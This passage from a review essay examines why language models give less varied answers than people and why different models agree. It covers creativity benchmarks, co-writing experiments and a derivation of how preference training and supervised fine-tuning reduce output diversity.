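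The people came from Prolific, a platform that pays participants in online studies. For the main comparison, Wenger and Kenett kept seven models, each from a different developer, so that closely related models could not raise the similarity. They joined each list into one text, embedded it, and measured one minus the cosine similarity between the embeddings for each pair of people and each pair of models. They also scored each list for originality, using distances in meaning between words. In the Alternate Uses Task, for example, a use scores higher if its words are far in meaning from the object.

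| Test | Distance between people | Distance between models | Originality, people | Originality, models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternate Uses | 0.738 | 0.459 | 0.696 | 0.711 |
| Forward Flow | 0.835 | 0.534 | 0.637 | 0.603 |
| Divergent Association | 0.819 | 0.665 | 0.753 | 0.801 |

Models scored slightly higher than people for originality on two tests and slightly lower on the third, so a reader of a single list would see nothing wrong with it. But lists from different models are much closer together than lists from different people. The gaps in distance are 1.4 to 2.2 standard deviations, and psychologists count 0.8 as large. Wenger and Kenett also report tiny p-values, which deserve less weight because the statistical test assumes independent observations. Seven models form only 21 pairs per prompt, and each model is in six of them.

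Some of the gap in the Alternate Uses Task may come from the form of the answers. The models' first answers were wordier than people's, so Wenger and Kenett reworded the prompt until the lengths roughly matched. They then repeated the analysis with only the single-word uses. The distance was 0.850 between people and 0.708 between models, a gap about half the size of the original. Most of the evidence supports their conclusion that the substance of the answers makes the models similar, but the smaller gap means that form may also contribute.

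The instructions differed too. People had to list "creative uses" for each object, while the models' prompt asked only for "uses". A separate experiment shows roughly how much this could matter. When a system prompt (a standing instruction that precedes the request) told the models to be as original and bold as possible and promised them $200 for the top score, the distance between them rose from 0.459 to 0.576, still well below the 0.738 between people. Telling the models to be bland and unoriginal also raised the distance, to 0.492.

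The Divergent Association Task avoids most of these problems because people and models both list exactly ten single words under nearly identical instructions. People's answers still vary more than models' answers do. But the gap is smallest on this test, so the larger gaps on the other two tests may overstate the difference.

Patel and colleagues used the same encoder on their version of the Alternate Uses Task and found that the distance between models fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. Their objects and instructions differed, so these figures are only roughly comparable with the human scores, but models seem to have started well below the human level and moved further from it.

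### When two answers count as different

In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) tried to count how many different answers a user can expect, which distances between lists do not measure. They call two answers different if someone who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other, so two stories with the same plot but different character names count as one answer.

The team labelled 1,100 pairs of model answers by this rule, trained a classifier on 1,000 of them and tested it on the other 100. Khoriaty and colleagues put this classifier's accuracy at 79%, as does the main text of *NoveltyBench*, but the *NoveltyBench* appendix gives 71%. With 100 test pairs, either figure has a margin of error of roughly eight or nine percentage points.

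Zhang and colleagues collected ten answers per prompt from each of 20 models, at a temperature of 1. They wrote 100 of the 1,100 prompts and took the rest from real conversations with ChatGPT. GPT-4o averaged 2.9 distinct answers out of ten, and three Claude models averaged between 1.8 and 2.0.

They also built a score that rewards variety only if the answers are good. It assumes that after each answer a user asks for another with probability $p$, which they set to 0.8:

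$$U = \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\, n_i\, u_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{p^{\,i-1}}{1 + p + \dots + p^{\,k-1}}$$

Here $U$ is the utility of $k$ answers. The weight $w_i$ shrinks for later answers because fewer users get that far. The term $n_i$ is 1 if answer $i$ is new and 0 if it repeats an earlier one, and $u_i$ is the answer's quality from 1 to 10, as estimated by a model trained to predict human preferences. Ten different answers of quality 8 give a utility of 8. If the last nine repeat the first, the utility drops to about 1.8.

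This score helps show whether the extra variety in small models' outputs is any good, a question the survey by Jiang and colleagues left open.

| Model | Parameters | Distinct answers out of 10 | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 6.74 | 2.81 |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 5.10 | 3.24 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 5.24 | 3.76 |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | 2.49 | 2.87 |
| Llama 3.1 | 405 billion | 3.20 | 3.39 |
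| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | 3.25 | 3.93 |
| Gemma 2 | 27 billion | 3.03 | 3.77 |

The smallest Llama model gives the most distinct answers and has the lowest utility in its family, so much of its variety consists of poor answers. But the smallest Gemma model ranks first in its family on both measures. Larger models tend to be less varied, although the 405-billion-parameter Llama gives more distinct answers than the 70-billion one, and GPT-4o gives slightly more than the smaller GPT-4o mini.

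For a human comparison, eight members of the team each answered the 100 prompts they had written. They named eight different cars when asked for the best car of 2023. The five GPT-4o replies to the same question printed in the paper all recommend the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid. Over the 100 prompts, the eight people gave more distinct answers than GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus or Gemini 2.0 Pro did when sampled eight times.

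Zhang and colleagues expect a broader group of people to vary even more, since all eight work or study at the same institution. That is reasonable, but other parts of the comparison favour the people. The eight were building a test of variety, so they knew what it rewarded. Their answers were also often a single word, such as "Jumpy" or "Teazle" as a name for a horse, whereas the classifier had learned from pairs of longer model answers. It may more readily classify two names as different than two paragraphs. It is believable that the people varied more than the models, but how much more is uncertain.

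### Plots that keep coming back

A story can repeat another story's plot without sharing its wording. Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes in AI*, had GPT-4 continue a very short story by Franz Kafka 100 times. In the story, a man hurrying to the station asks a policeman the way. Kafka's policeman tells him to give it up and turns his back. None of GPT-4's continuations resembled this ending. In 50 of them the policeman directs the man to the second street on the left, in 18 to the second on the right, and in 16 he mentions a bakery.

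To measure such repetition, they cut stories into segments of 30 or 50 words. At each point in a story, they had a model write 20 new continuations. GPT-4 then judged whether anything like a given later segment appeared in them. If $p_{i,j}$ is the share of continuations from point $j$ that contain something like segment $i$, the segment's score is

$$SG_i = \frac{-\sum_{j=1}^{i-1} \lambda^{j} \ln p_{i,j}}{\sum_{j=1}^{i-1} \lambda^{j}}$$

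A high score means the model rarely reproduces the segment. With $\lambda = 0.9$, continuations from early points get more weight, because less of the plot is fixed by then. On 20 test pairs, GPT-4's judgments had a correlation of 0.85 with the average of four human judges, compared with 0.50 for embedding similarity.

Xu and colleagues compared human originals with versions by GPT-4 and Llama 3, using 50 prompts from a Reddit forum for short stories and 50 from summaries of television episodes. The human segments scored higher in every comparison, by more than six points against Llama 3. Plots also recurred across the two models. When the researchers checked Llama 3's plots in a subset of 40 stories against continuations by GPT-4 instead of Llama 3, the scores rose by only 0.6 points for the television plots and 1.6 for the Reddit prompts.

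The six points are hard to interpret. In the paper's example story, segments score either 3.00 or 13.82. The lower value is $-\ln(1/20)$, the score for a segment that appears in one of 20 continuations. The higher is $-\ln(10^{-6})$, which suggests that the team assigns a probability of one in a million to any segment that never appears. The average score therefore depends mostly on how many segments the model never reproduces, and the size of the gap depends on the probability chosen for them.

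A more basic problem is that the human stories are compared with continuations written by models, not by other people. If fifty people ended a story with the same twist, all fifty would score well as long as the models never produced it. Xu and colleagues also generated the continuations with a top-p of 0.5, which drops many of the less likely words at each step and so makes rare plots less likely to appear. They show convincingly that models repeat their own and each other's plots and that people write plots that models seldom write, but not how often people repeat one another. People may do so more on some prompts than others, since prompts that led to low-scoring stories from GPT-4 also tended to lead to low-scoring stories from people (correlation 0.48).

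### Better ideas, less variety

Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026) measured quality and variety separately in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*. In 2021, before chatbots were in wide use, 50 students in an MBA course proposed products for college students that could sell for $50 or less. Terwiesch and colleagues drew 200 of these ideas at random and had GPT-4 write 200 more. For half of the GPT-4 ideas, the prompt included six ideas that had done well in earlier classes. College-age Americans then rated how likely they were to buy each product, with about 20 ratings per idea.

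| | Students | GPT-4, no examples | GPT-4, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Average purchase intent | 40.4% | 46.4% | 49.3% |
| Ideas among the best-rated 40 | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Rated novelty | 40.6% | 36.7% | 36.1% |
| Mean similarity within the set | 0.221 | 0.414 | 0.428 |

GPT-4's ideas sold better than the students' and were much more alike. Writing style doesn't explain the sales, because the ratings of the students' ideas barely changed when a model rewrote them in GPT-4's style. Style doesn't explain much of the similarity either. After a model rephrased all 400 ideas, 80 to 90% of the gap in similarity between the students' ideas and GPT-4's remained. This result covers only these products, but it matters for the dispute over the Artificial Hivemind survey, where a shared style might have raised the similarity of answers that contain different ideas.

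Not all of the students' variety was useful. The further a student's idea was from the nearest GPT-4 idea, the less people wanted to buy it. When Terwiesch and colleagues split the ideas at the median for purchase intent and for novelty, the students and GPT-4 had the same number of ideas above both medians. GPT-4 had more ideas that were appealing but familiar, and the students had more that were novel but unappealing. A company that needs one good product would do well with GPT-4's list. A company that wants to explore a market would miss some ideas by relying on that list, although few customers would want some of those ideas.

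They also reanalysed three earlier studies and found the models' ideas more alike than people's in every comparison. The gap was small for GPT-3 on the Alternate Uses Task (a mean similarity of 0.19, against 0.17 for people) and larger for GPT-4 on a test that asks for the consequences of an imagined event (0.27 against 0.11). For problems that new recycling and reuse businesses might solve, mean similarity was 0.25 for people and between 0.45 and 0.64 for GPT-4, depending on the prompt. The gap varies so much between tasks that no single figure describes how much narrower models are.

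### Whom to compare with whom

These studies mostly compare many people, who each answer once or a few times, with one model that answers repeatedly. Zhang and colleagues point out that a single person asked repeatedly for the best car of 2023 would probably name the same car every time. Compared with that person, GPT-4o is not unusually repetitive.

The right comparison depends on the claim. If the claim is that people's answers become more alike when they adopt a model's, the baseline should be a crowd. The model should then answer each time without its earlier answers in context, because many people put similar questions to the same model in separate conversations. If the claim is about what a model can produce, it should have its earlier answers in context, since a person asked for a second idea remembers the first.

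The difference between these two ways of asking is large. When Zhang and colleagues kept all previous answers in the conversation and asked for a different one each time, all three models roughly matched the eight people in variety. Terwiesch and colleagues found the same pattern with the student ideas, measuring variety as one minus the mean similarity.

| Source of 100 product ideas | Variety |
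|---|---|
| Students (200 ideas) | 0.773 |
| Four models, 25 ideas from each | 0.763 |
| GPT-4o, sampled from lists of 100 | 0.679 |
| GPT-4o, one idea per conversation | 0.452 |

When GPT-4o gives one idea per conversation, it gives its most likely idea every time. In a list of a hundred, it has to give others. The gap between GPT-4o and the students is more than three times as large with separate conversations (0.321) as with long lists (0.094), although the model and the task are the same. The claim that a model gives separate users less variety than they would produce themselves therefore holds up well, but the claim that models are unable to produce such variety does not.

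The row for four models is harder to reconcile with Wenger and Kenett's tests, in which seven models were far more alike than people. The pool combined ideas from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek models, and its small difference from the students was not statistically significant. Of the 4,950 pairs in such a pool, 3,750 join ideas from two different models. Using the four models' own scores for the remaining pairs gives an average distance of about 0.77 between ideas from different models, the same as between the students' ideas.

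The long lists are one likely reason for the difference. A model asked for a hundred ideas runs out of popular ones and has to give rarer ones, where models may differ more. Wenger and Kenett compared whole lists of at most ten uses per object, so any favourites the models shared made the lists more similar. If this is right, models from different companies agree on their first few ideas, which are the only ones most users read, and agree less on the rest.

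A model's ideas can also be as far apart, on average, as people's without including the same ideas. For each of the 200 student ideas, Terwiesch and colleagues found the nearest idea in a pool from GPT-4o. The average distance to the nearest idea fell from 0.546 with a pool of 100 to 0.478 with 1,000 and was still falling. For the student idea that was hardest to match, the distance fell only from 0.762 to 0.711. Judging these figures would require the same measurement for a second class of students, who would also miss some of the first class's ideas.

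Crowdworkers who secretly use models are a problem for any human baseline, as Schaeffer and colleagues' abandoned pilot shows. Estimates of how often this happens vary widely, and Terwiesch and colleagues cite audits that put AI contamination on Prolific at about 4% or possibly below 1%. But contamination can hardly have created the gap between people and models, because it would make the human answers more like one another and more like the models' answers, which would shrink the gap. The student ideas date from 2021, so few if any can have come from a chatbot. Wenger and Kenett also compared their 102 participants' answers with answers that researchers had collected in person before chatbots spread. The older answers were slightly more varied on one test and slightly less varied on the other two.

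People in a group also have different jobs, incomes and memories, while repeated runs of a model don't. One of the eight answers about the best car is "We decided on a Mazda CX5", which reports what a particular household bought. Much human variety may come from such facts, and a model with no car or household can't be expected to supply them unprompted. Even if this explains the gap, a user who wants to hear what different people think still gets one recommendation. The choice of group also matters. Eight colleagues and one MBA class are fairly uniform groups, and both were more varied than a single model. The 102 people in Wenger and Kenett's study ranged from their late teens to over 55, so part of their larger spread may reflect how mixed the group was.

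Whether a model should reproduce that spread depends partly on values. Zhang and colleagues note that users may want a consistent recommendation for a car but different results from a die roll, and that medical or legal questions call for consistency. Their benchmark includes both the car and die-roll prompts and counts a repeated answer as a failure on either.

### People who take ideas from a model

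People often read a model's suggestions and then write something of their own. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, studied this in an online experiment in which some writers of short stories received ideas from a language model and others worked alone. Readers rated the assisted stories as more creative, better written and more enjoyable, and the less creative writers gained the most. But the assisted stories were more similar to one another. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, because each writer does better with the model's ideas but the group produces a narrower range of stories.

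Later work has partly confirmed this. Terwiesch and colleagues describe a dispute over an experiment by Lee and Chung, in which people who used ChatGPT for everyday tasks, such as choosing a gift, came up with more creative ideas than people who used web search or no tool. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, who also worked on the product-idea study, reanalysed the data and found that the ChatGPT users' ideas were less varied as a set. Lee and Chung published a reply. Their experiment was designed to measure individual creativity, so it is weaker evidence about variety across a group than an experiment designed to measure that variety. Xu and colleagues cite two more experiments in which help from a model made a group's output less varied, one of them on argumentative essays.

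Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2024), in *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, found the opposite. More than 800 volunteers from over 40 countries read a set of example ideas, then thought of creative uses for objects such as a tire or a shoe. Depending on the condition, none, a few or many of the examples came from ChatGPT, and the rest came from earlier participants in the same condition. Only some people saw labels identifying the AI ideas. Each new answer became an example for later participants, so the researchers could follow how ideas developed over time.

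People's ideas varied more, and the variety grew faster during the experiment, when many of the examples came from ChatGPT. A few AI examples did not affect variety. Neither many nor a few AI examples made the ideas more creative on average, as scored by a model trained to predict human ratings of originality. Labelling the AI ideas had no overall effect.

The control groups may explain why this result differs from Doshi and Hauser's. Doshi and Hauser's unassisted writers saw no one else's ideas, whereas Ashkinaze and colleagues' control group read the latest ideas from earlier members of the same group, which could itself make people converge. Ideas from ChatGPT may have reduced that convergence by bringing in something from outside the group. If so, a model's suggestions narrow the output of people who would otherwise think independently but widen the output of people who would otherwise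 copy one another. Testing this directly would require both control groups in the same experiment, which neither study had.

Ashkinaze and colleagues also studied a different kind of contact with the model, which they call passive exposure: people see AI ideas without asking for them or being told to use them. This resembles reading AI-written text online. Someone who asks a chatbot for a story idea has already decided to consider its suggestion and may follow it more closely. The experiment, which used ChatGPT-3.5, asked for one short idea at a time, so it provides little evidence about longer work such as stories or essays, where a model's suggestion can shape the whole piece.

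## Why one model repeats itself and why different models agree

Something that makes one model repeat itself does not necessarily make different models agree, because each model could repeat a different response. An explanation of similarity between models therefore has to show why they favour the same responses.

Most of the research is about why one model repeats itself, and much of it is about preference training. In this part of post-training, developers steer a model towards answers that people, or other models acting as judges, rate more highly.

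### What preference training does to the odds

In the standard method, raters compare pairs of answers and developers fit a reward model to their choices. The reward model gives each answer $y$ a score $r(y)$, which is higher for answers that raters tend to choose. The developers then train the language model to earn high scores, with a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. For one prompt, training maximises

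$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

Here $\pi_0(y)$ is the starting model's probability of giving answer $y$, and $\pi(y)$ is the trained model's. The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, written $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_0)$, which is zero when the two models are identical and grows as they become more different. $\beta$ is the weight on this penalty.

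To find the best $\pi$, write $r(y)$ as $\beta \ln e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and move it inside the logarithm:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

The denominator is nearly a probability distribution. Dividing it by its total, $Z = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$, turns it into one, which we can call $\pi^*$. Then

$$J(\pi) = \beta \ln Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi^*)$$

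Since $Z$ does not depend on $\pi$ and the divergence is never negative, $J$ is largest when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$:

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

So training multiplies the odds of answer $a$ over answer $b$ by $e^{(r(a)-r(b))/\beta}$. If the river and the thief earn the same reward, that factor is 1, and a model that chose the river four times as often as the thief before training still does so afterward. Preference training of this kind does not narrow the choice among answers with equal rewards.

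But a small difference in reward has a large effect when $\beta$ is small. Reward models usually follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the odds that a rater picks $a$ over $b$ are $e^{r(a)-r(b)}$. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the river to the thief. The odds are 1.5, so the rewards differ by $\ln 1.5 \approx 0.41$. With $\beta = 0.1$, training multiplies the river's odds by $1.5^{10} \approx 58$. A model that initially used the two equally often would then choose the river 98% of the time, even though only 60% of raters preferred it.

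### A taste for the familiar

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that rewards lean in one particular direction. (This is a different group from the one behind *NoveltyBench*.) They cite psychological research showing that people like text that is familiar and easy to process, and they suggest that raters carry this taste into their judgments. As a stand-in for familiarity they use the log-probability of the answer under the starting model. Leaving out a noise term that is the same for every answer to a prompt, the reward becomes

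$$r(y) = u(y) + \alpha \ln \pi_0(y)$$

where $u(y)$ is the answer's true quality and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. Putting this into the optimum gives

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{u(y)/\beta}$$

The last factor is the same for equally good answers, so each answer's final probability is proportional to its starting probability raised to the power $1+\alpha/\beta$. When $\alpha$ is positive, this power is greater than 1 and favours answers that were already likely. The effect resembles lowering the temperature, except that it acts on whole answers instead of single tokens and is part of the model itself.

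Suppose four equally good ideas start with shares of 0.50, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.15, and $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, so the power is 2. Their squares are 0.25, 0.04, 0.0225 and 0.0225, which add up to 0.335. Dividing each square by that total gives the new shares.

| | First idea | Second | Third | Fourth | Effective number of ideas | Chance that two draws match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 3.4 | 0.34 |
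| After | 0.75 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 2.3 | 0.58 |

The last column is the sum of the squared shares. The two draws can come from one model asked twice or from two models with the same shares, so in this case repetition and agreement rise together. But agreement can fall if the second model has the shares of the first two ideas swapped, so that its most common idea is the second one. Training still raises each model's chance of repeating itself from 0.34 to 0.58, but the chance that the two models match each other falls from about 0.25 to 0.19. Typicality bias by itself can therefore explain repetition, but it explains agreement only between models that had the same most common idea before training.

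The example also treats each idea as a single sentence, but the formula applies to whole answers, and one idea can be worded in many ways. If the river is more common only because it has more wordings, none of them likelier than a typical thief sentence, then squaring all the probabilities does not change its share. Sharpening increases the most common idea's share only if that idea also has the likeliest sentences.

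Zhang, Yu and colleagues tested for the bias in HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, the more probable answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 using probabilities from the Llama 3.1 405B base model and 0.65 using those from the GLM-4.5 base model, each with a standard error of about 0.07. An answer's chance of getting the higher helpfulness rating rose by 17 to 19 percentage points when the difference in probability went from one standard deviation below average to one above. In four other preference datasets, the preferred answer was the more probable one 54 to 62% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. GPT-4 made the judgments in one of those datasets, so the pattern isn't confined to human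 raters.

These results support the direction of the bias better than its size. The formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, which is a sum over its tokens, but the team fitted $\alpha$ to the average per token. For answers of 100 tokens, the sum is 100 times the average, so an $\alpha$ of 0.57 on the fitted scale becomes 0.0057 in the formula. With $\beta = 0.1$, the power is then about 1.06, whereas using 0.57 directly would give 6.7. Equally correct answers can also differ in quality. Clear writing tends to be both more probable and more helpful, so part of the measured $\alpha$ may come from raters preferring better answers.

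If the bias is as strong as the theory requires, better reward models will not remove it, because an accurate model of people's preferences will reproduce their preference for conventional text. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) makes this point and adds that more preference data does not remove the effect either.

### Which stage of training narrows a model

Typicality bias acts through preferences, so it should reduce variety at the training stage that uses them. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method derived above, is such a stage, and it usually follows supervised fine-tuning on example answers. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) compared the two stages in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. Models trained with RLHF handled unfamiliar inputs better than models with supervised fine-tuning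 alone, but their answers varied less, both when one prompt was repeated and across different prompts.

That comparison starts from a model that has already had some post-training. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) instead compared the base model Llama 3.1 with four post-trained versions. Each model was asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10 until it had given 1,500 valid answers. The post-trained versions strongly favoured 7, and their answers were roughly ten or more times as far from an even spread as the base model's. The base model's most common answer was also 7, but by a much smaller margin, and people asked for a random number favour it too. Raising the base model's probabilities to a power, then rescaling them to sum to 1, would enlarge a small preference in this way. For example, if a base model answers 7 with a probability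 of 15% and each other number with a probability of 8.5%, a power of 5 raises the probability of 7 to about 63%.

They also had the models play games in which predictability is a disadvantage. In rock-paper-scissors, the opponent was a program that read the model's probabilities and played the move that beats its most likely choice. In hide-and-seek, a similar program searched the most likely hiding place. Three of the post-trained models come from successive stages of training in one family, Tulu 3. Zhang, Yu and colleagues used the same family to measure the variety of poems, as one minus mean cosine similarity. The table combines the two studies' results for models with 70 billion parameters. The game scores are the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost. A perfectly random player would score 0 in the first game and 71.4 in the second.

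| Stage | Rock-paper-scissors | Hide-and-seek | Variety of poems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | −15.0 | 51.0 | 45.4% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | −21.3 | 6.2 | 20.8% |
| After preference training | −34.0 | −30.2 | 10.8% |

Preference training here means direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from the comparisons without a separate reward model. A final stage of reinforcement learning barely changed the game scores, which ended at −33.6 in both games.

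Supervised fine-tuning and preference training both reduced variety. For the poems, the drop was larger in supervised fine-tuning (25 points) than in preference training (10 points). Supervised fine-tuning uses no preference comparisons, so typicality bias in those comparisons can't have directly caused the larger drop. The bias might have contributed indirectly if the example answers came from models that had already been through preference training.

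Some of the base model's variety also has little value to readers. West and Potts held four small poetry contests, each on a different topic with five poems per model, and had people compare the poems in pairs. The base model won all four contests on originality and none on pleasantness. It won one on preference, but its typical poem ranked below those of the post-trained models. Preference had a rank correlation of 0.34 with pleasantness and −0.08 with originality. Four contests are few, but training on such preferences would reduce originality.

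The most detailed comparison of training stages uses Olmo 3, a family of open models whose training data is also public. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed three lines of training from the same 7-billion-parameter base model. The Think line writes out its reasoning before it answers, while the Instruct line answers directly. The RL-Zero line skips supervised fine-tuning and preference training and goes straight to reinforcement learning. The researchers sampled 16 answers per prompt across 15 tasks, from summaries to stories, and measured the mean cosine distance between the answers.

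| Change in variety, as a share of the base model's | Think | Instruct | RL-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | −62% | −38% | none |
| Preference training | −4% | −23% | none |
| Reinforcement learning | +4% | −5% | −7% |
| Variety left at the end | 38% | 34% | 93% |

Think and Instruct go through the same three stages but lose their variety at different points. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to the data. The example answers for Think came from only two other models, while those for Instruct came from a wider mix. They claim only that the loss varies with the data, since the two sets of examples differ in more than the number of sources. Instruct's fine-tuning also started from the Think model after its own fine-tuning, when it had already lost 62% of its variety. Instruct regained some of it, which shows that supervised fine-tuning can increase variety as well as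 reduce it.

That fits the objective of supervised fine-tuning. If the example answers use idea $y$ with frequency $q(y)$, training minimises $-\sum_y q(y)\ln\pi(y)$, which is lowest when $\pi = q$. The model should therefore copy the proportions in its examples, without further favouring the most common idea. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* confirms this in experiments. Before fine-tuning, answers were less varied than the target or more varied, depending on the model and dataset, and fine-tuning moved them towards the target in both cases. If fine-tuning makes a model's answers less varied, a lack of variety in the examples is the first cause to suspect.

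RL-Zero's 93% is limited evidence about how reinforcement learning affects variety, because the training seems not to have changed how these models write stories. The rewards covered things like mathematics and code, and a judge preferred the RL-Zero models' stories to the base model's only about half the time. In the Instruct line, the reinforcement learning stage removed 37% of the base model's variety on one set of school mathematics problems, where the reward did apply. The Think and Instruct models lost 63% of their variety in stories, but the judge preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

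Karouzos and colleagues also checked how much of the lost variety came from dropping wrong answers, by measuring variety among correct answers only. For instructions with checkable requirements, such as a fixed format, 83% of the loss remained. For one set of programming problems, only 38% remained, so most of the variety the model lost there was in its mistakes. Metaphors can't be analyzed this way because they aren't correct or incorrect.

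Two features of the reply's format might also reduce variety. One is written-out reasoning, which might lead a model to the same conclusion each time. When the team made the Think models skip it, accuracy fell on hard tasks but variety didn't return, apart from a small increase in the variety of stories. The other is the chat template, the fixed set of markers that tells a model where the user's message ends and its own reply begins. Karouzos and colleagues cite *The Price of Format* (2025) as finding that chat templates can themselves cause a collapse in variety. These markers appear throughout the training of post-trained models but not in that of base models, so comparing the two can mix the effect of the template with the effect of the training.

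### Judges and equally good answers

In the derivation, equally good answers keep their starting odds only if the reward model scores them equally. Jiang and colleagues, who ran the Artificial Hivemind survey, suspected that reward models fail to do this, and collected 31,250 human judgments to test it. For each of 50 prompts from the survey, 25 people rated each of 15 answers from 1 to 5 (18,750 ratings), and 25 people chose between the two answers in each of ten pairs (12,500 comparisons). People often disagreed about which answer was better.

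Jiang and colleagues compared the average human judgment with three kinds of automatic score: the probability that each of 56 language models gave to the answer, the scores of six leading reward models, and the ratings of four language models prompted to act as judges. All three matched human judgment less well when the comparison included only answers of similar quality, or only answers that people disagreed about. Both results held when they chose the subsets in other ways.

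Part of this drop is arithmetic. Suppose an automatic score equals the average human rating plus an independent error with the same variance. The correlation between the two is then 0.71. Among answers whose human ratings have half the standard deviation, the error stays the same size and the correlation falls to 0.45, even though the scorer is no worse. Selecting similarly rated answers will always have this effect to some degree, so lower correlations don't prove that reward models have special trouble with ties.

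Errors in the reward model could still cause repetition. An error that hardly matters between a good answer and a bad one decides which of two good answers training favors, and dividing it by a small $\beta$ magnifies it. A more direct test would take answers that people rate equally and measure how much their reward model scores differ. If the differences are large compared with $\beta$, training will favor some of these answers over others.

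### Why different companies' models share favourites

The simplest reason for two models to agree is that both learned the most common answer in human writing. If people mostly compare time to a river, then models trained on different collections of web pages will still start out with the river as their most likely comparison. Companies may also train on many of the same pages, which would give their models the same quirks. These two causes are hard to tell apart from outside, but a company could avoid the shared quirks by gathering different text, while it could do little about answers that are common throughout human writing.

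*A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* attributes the narrow range of a model's ideas to its learning from everybody. Each person knows a small and distinctive part of what humanity knows, so a birdwatcher asked for a fitness product might propose a hiking app that follows migrating birds. A model pools everyone's text into one distribution, in which the birdwatcher's idea has almost no weight, and post-training then averages the preferences of many raters. The paper's argument is about separate conversations with one model, but it also applies to two models, since two averages over much the same population will be close to each other.

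The evidence that favourites come from human text is decent but scattered. The number 7 is a favourite of people, of a base model and, far more strongly, of its post-trained versions. When Zhang, Yu and colleagues asked models directly to name a US state, the models returned to a few, such as California and Texas. The team then tried its remedy for repetition, which was to ask Claude 4 Sonnet to list states with probabilities. The average over ten attempts came close to how often each state appears in RedPajama, a public collection of web text (a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.12). Anthropic does not publish Claude's training data, but a match with a collection that others assembled is what one would expect if large samples of the web are broadly alike. An equivalent test for the river metaphor would be to ask base models from several companies to complete a metaphor about time and compare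 the answers with counts from text that people wrote before chatbots.

When models share a starting point, post-training can make them agree more even if the companies have no further contact, as in the example of four ideas. This could explain the growing similarity that Patel and colleagues measured.

Training on other models' outputs is a more direct route to agreement between models. Developers do this, and Olmo 3 documents it in detail. Its Think model was trained on about 2.3 million examples of reasoning by Alibaba's QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, and its Instruct model on text by OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, among other sources. A model that imitates another's answers should pick up the ones it gives most often. But Karouzos and colleagues measured variety within each Olmo model and did not compare its answers with those of the models whose outputs it was trained on, so their results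 don't show how much agreement this training creates.

In their survey, Jiang and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT models and Alibaba's Qwen models tend to resemble even models from other families, which hints at the same explanation. This could happen if many developers had trained on GPT outputs, or if chatbot text had spread through the web pages that developers all collect for training. It could also happen if the GPT models gave the most conventional answers, which would make them similar to every other model. Jiang and colleagues mention shared data and contamination by synthetic text as possible explanations, but leave the causes to later research, noting that the companies keep their training details private.

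Similar preference data could make models agree in two ways. If raters everywhere favour familiar answers, each company's training will sharpen its model towards that model's starting favourites, and the models will agree to the extent that those favourites coincide. A shared grader, such as a GPT model that supplies preference judgments for several companies, could also give the models a favourite that none of them had before. For example, the two models with swapped favourites from earlier matched about 25% of the time. If a common reward model scores the third idea 0.3 higher than the rest and $\beta$ is 0.1, training multiplies that idea's odds by $e^3 \approx 20$. Both models then give it 78% of the time, and they match 62% of the time.

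GPT models already grade training data for other models. They judged some of the preference pairs for Olmo's Instruct line, and GPT-4 labelled one of the widely used preference datasets in which Zhang, Yu and colleagues found typicality bias. No experiment has yet trained the same starting model with different graders, or different starting models with the same grader, and then compared their answers.

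Of these causes, a shared set of favourites from human writing has the best support, since the preference for the number 7 appears before post-training, and post-training clearly strengthens it. It is also the only cause that requires no connection between companies beyond learning from what people write. The other two are plausible and may have large effects. A good test for both would be to look for a favourite that is common among post-trained models but rare in base models and human text, because human writing could not be its source.

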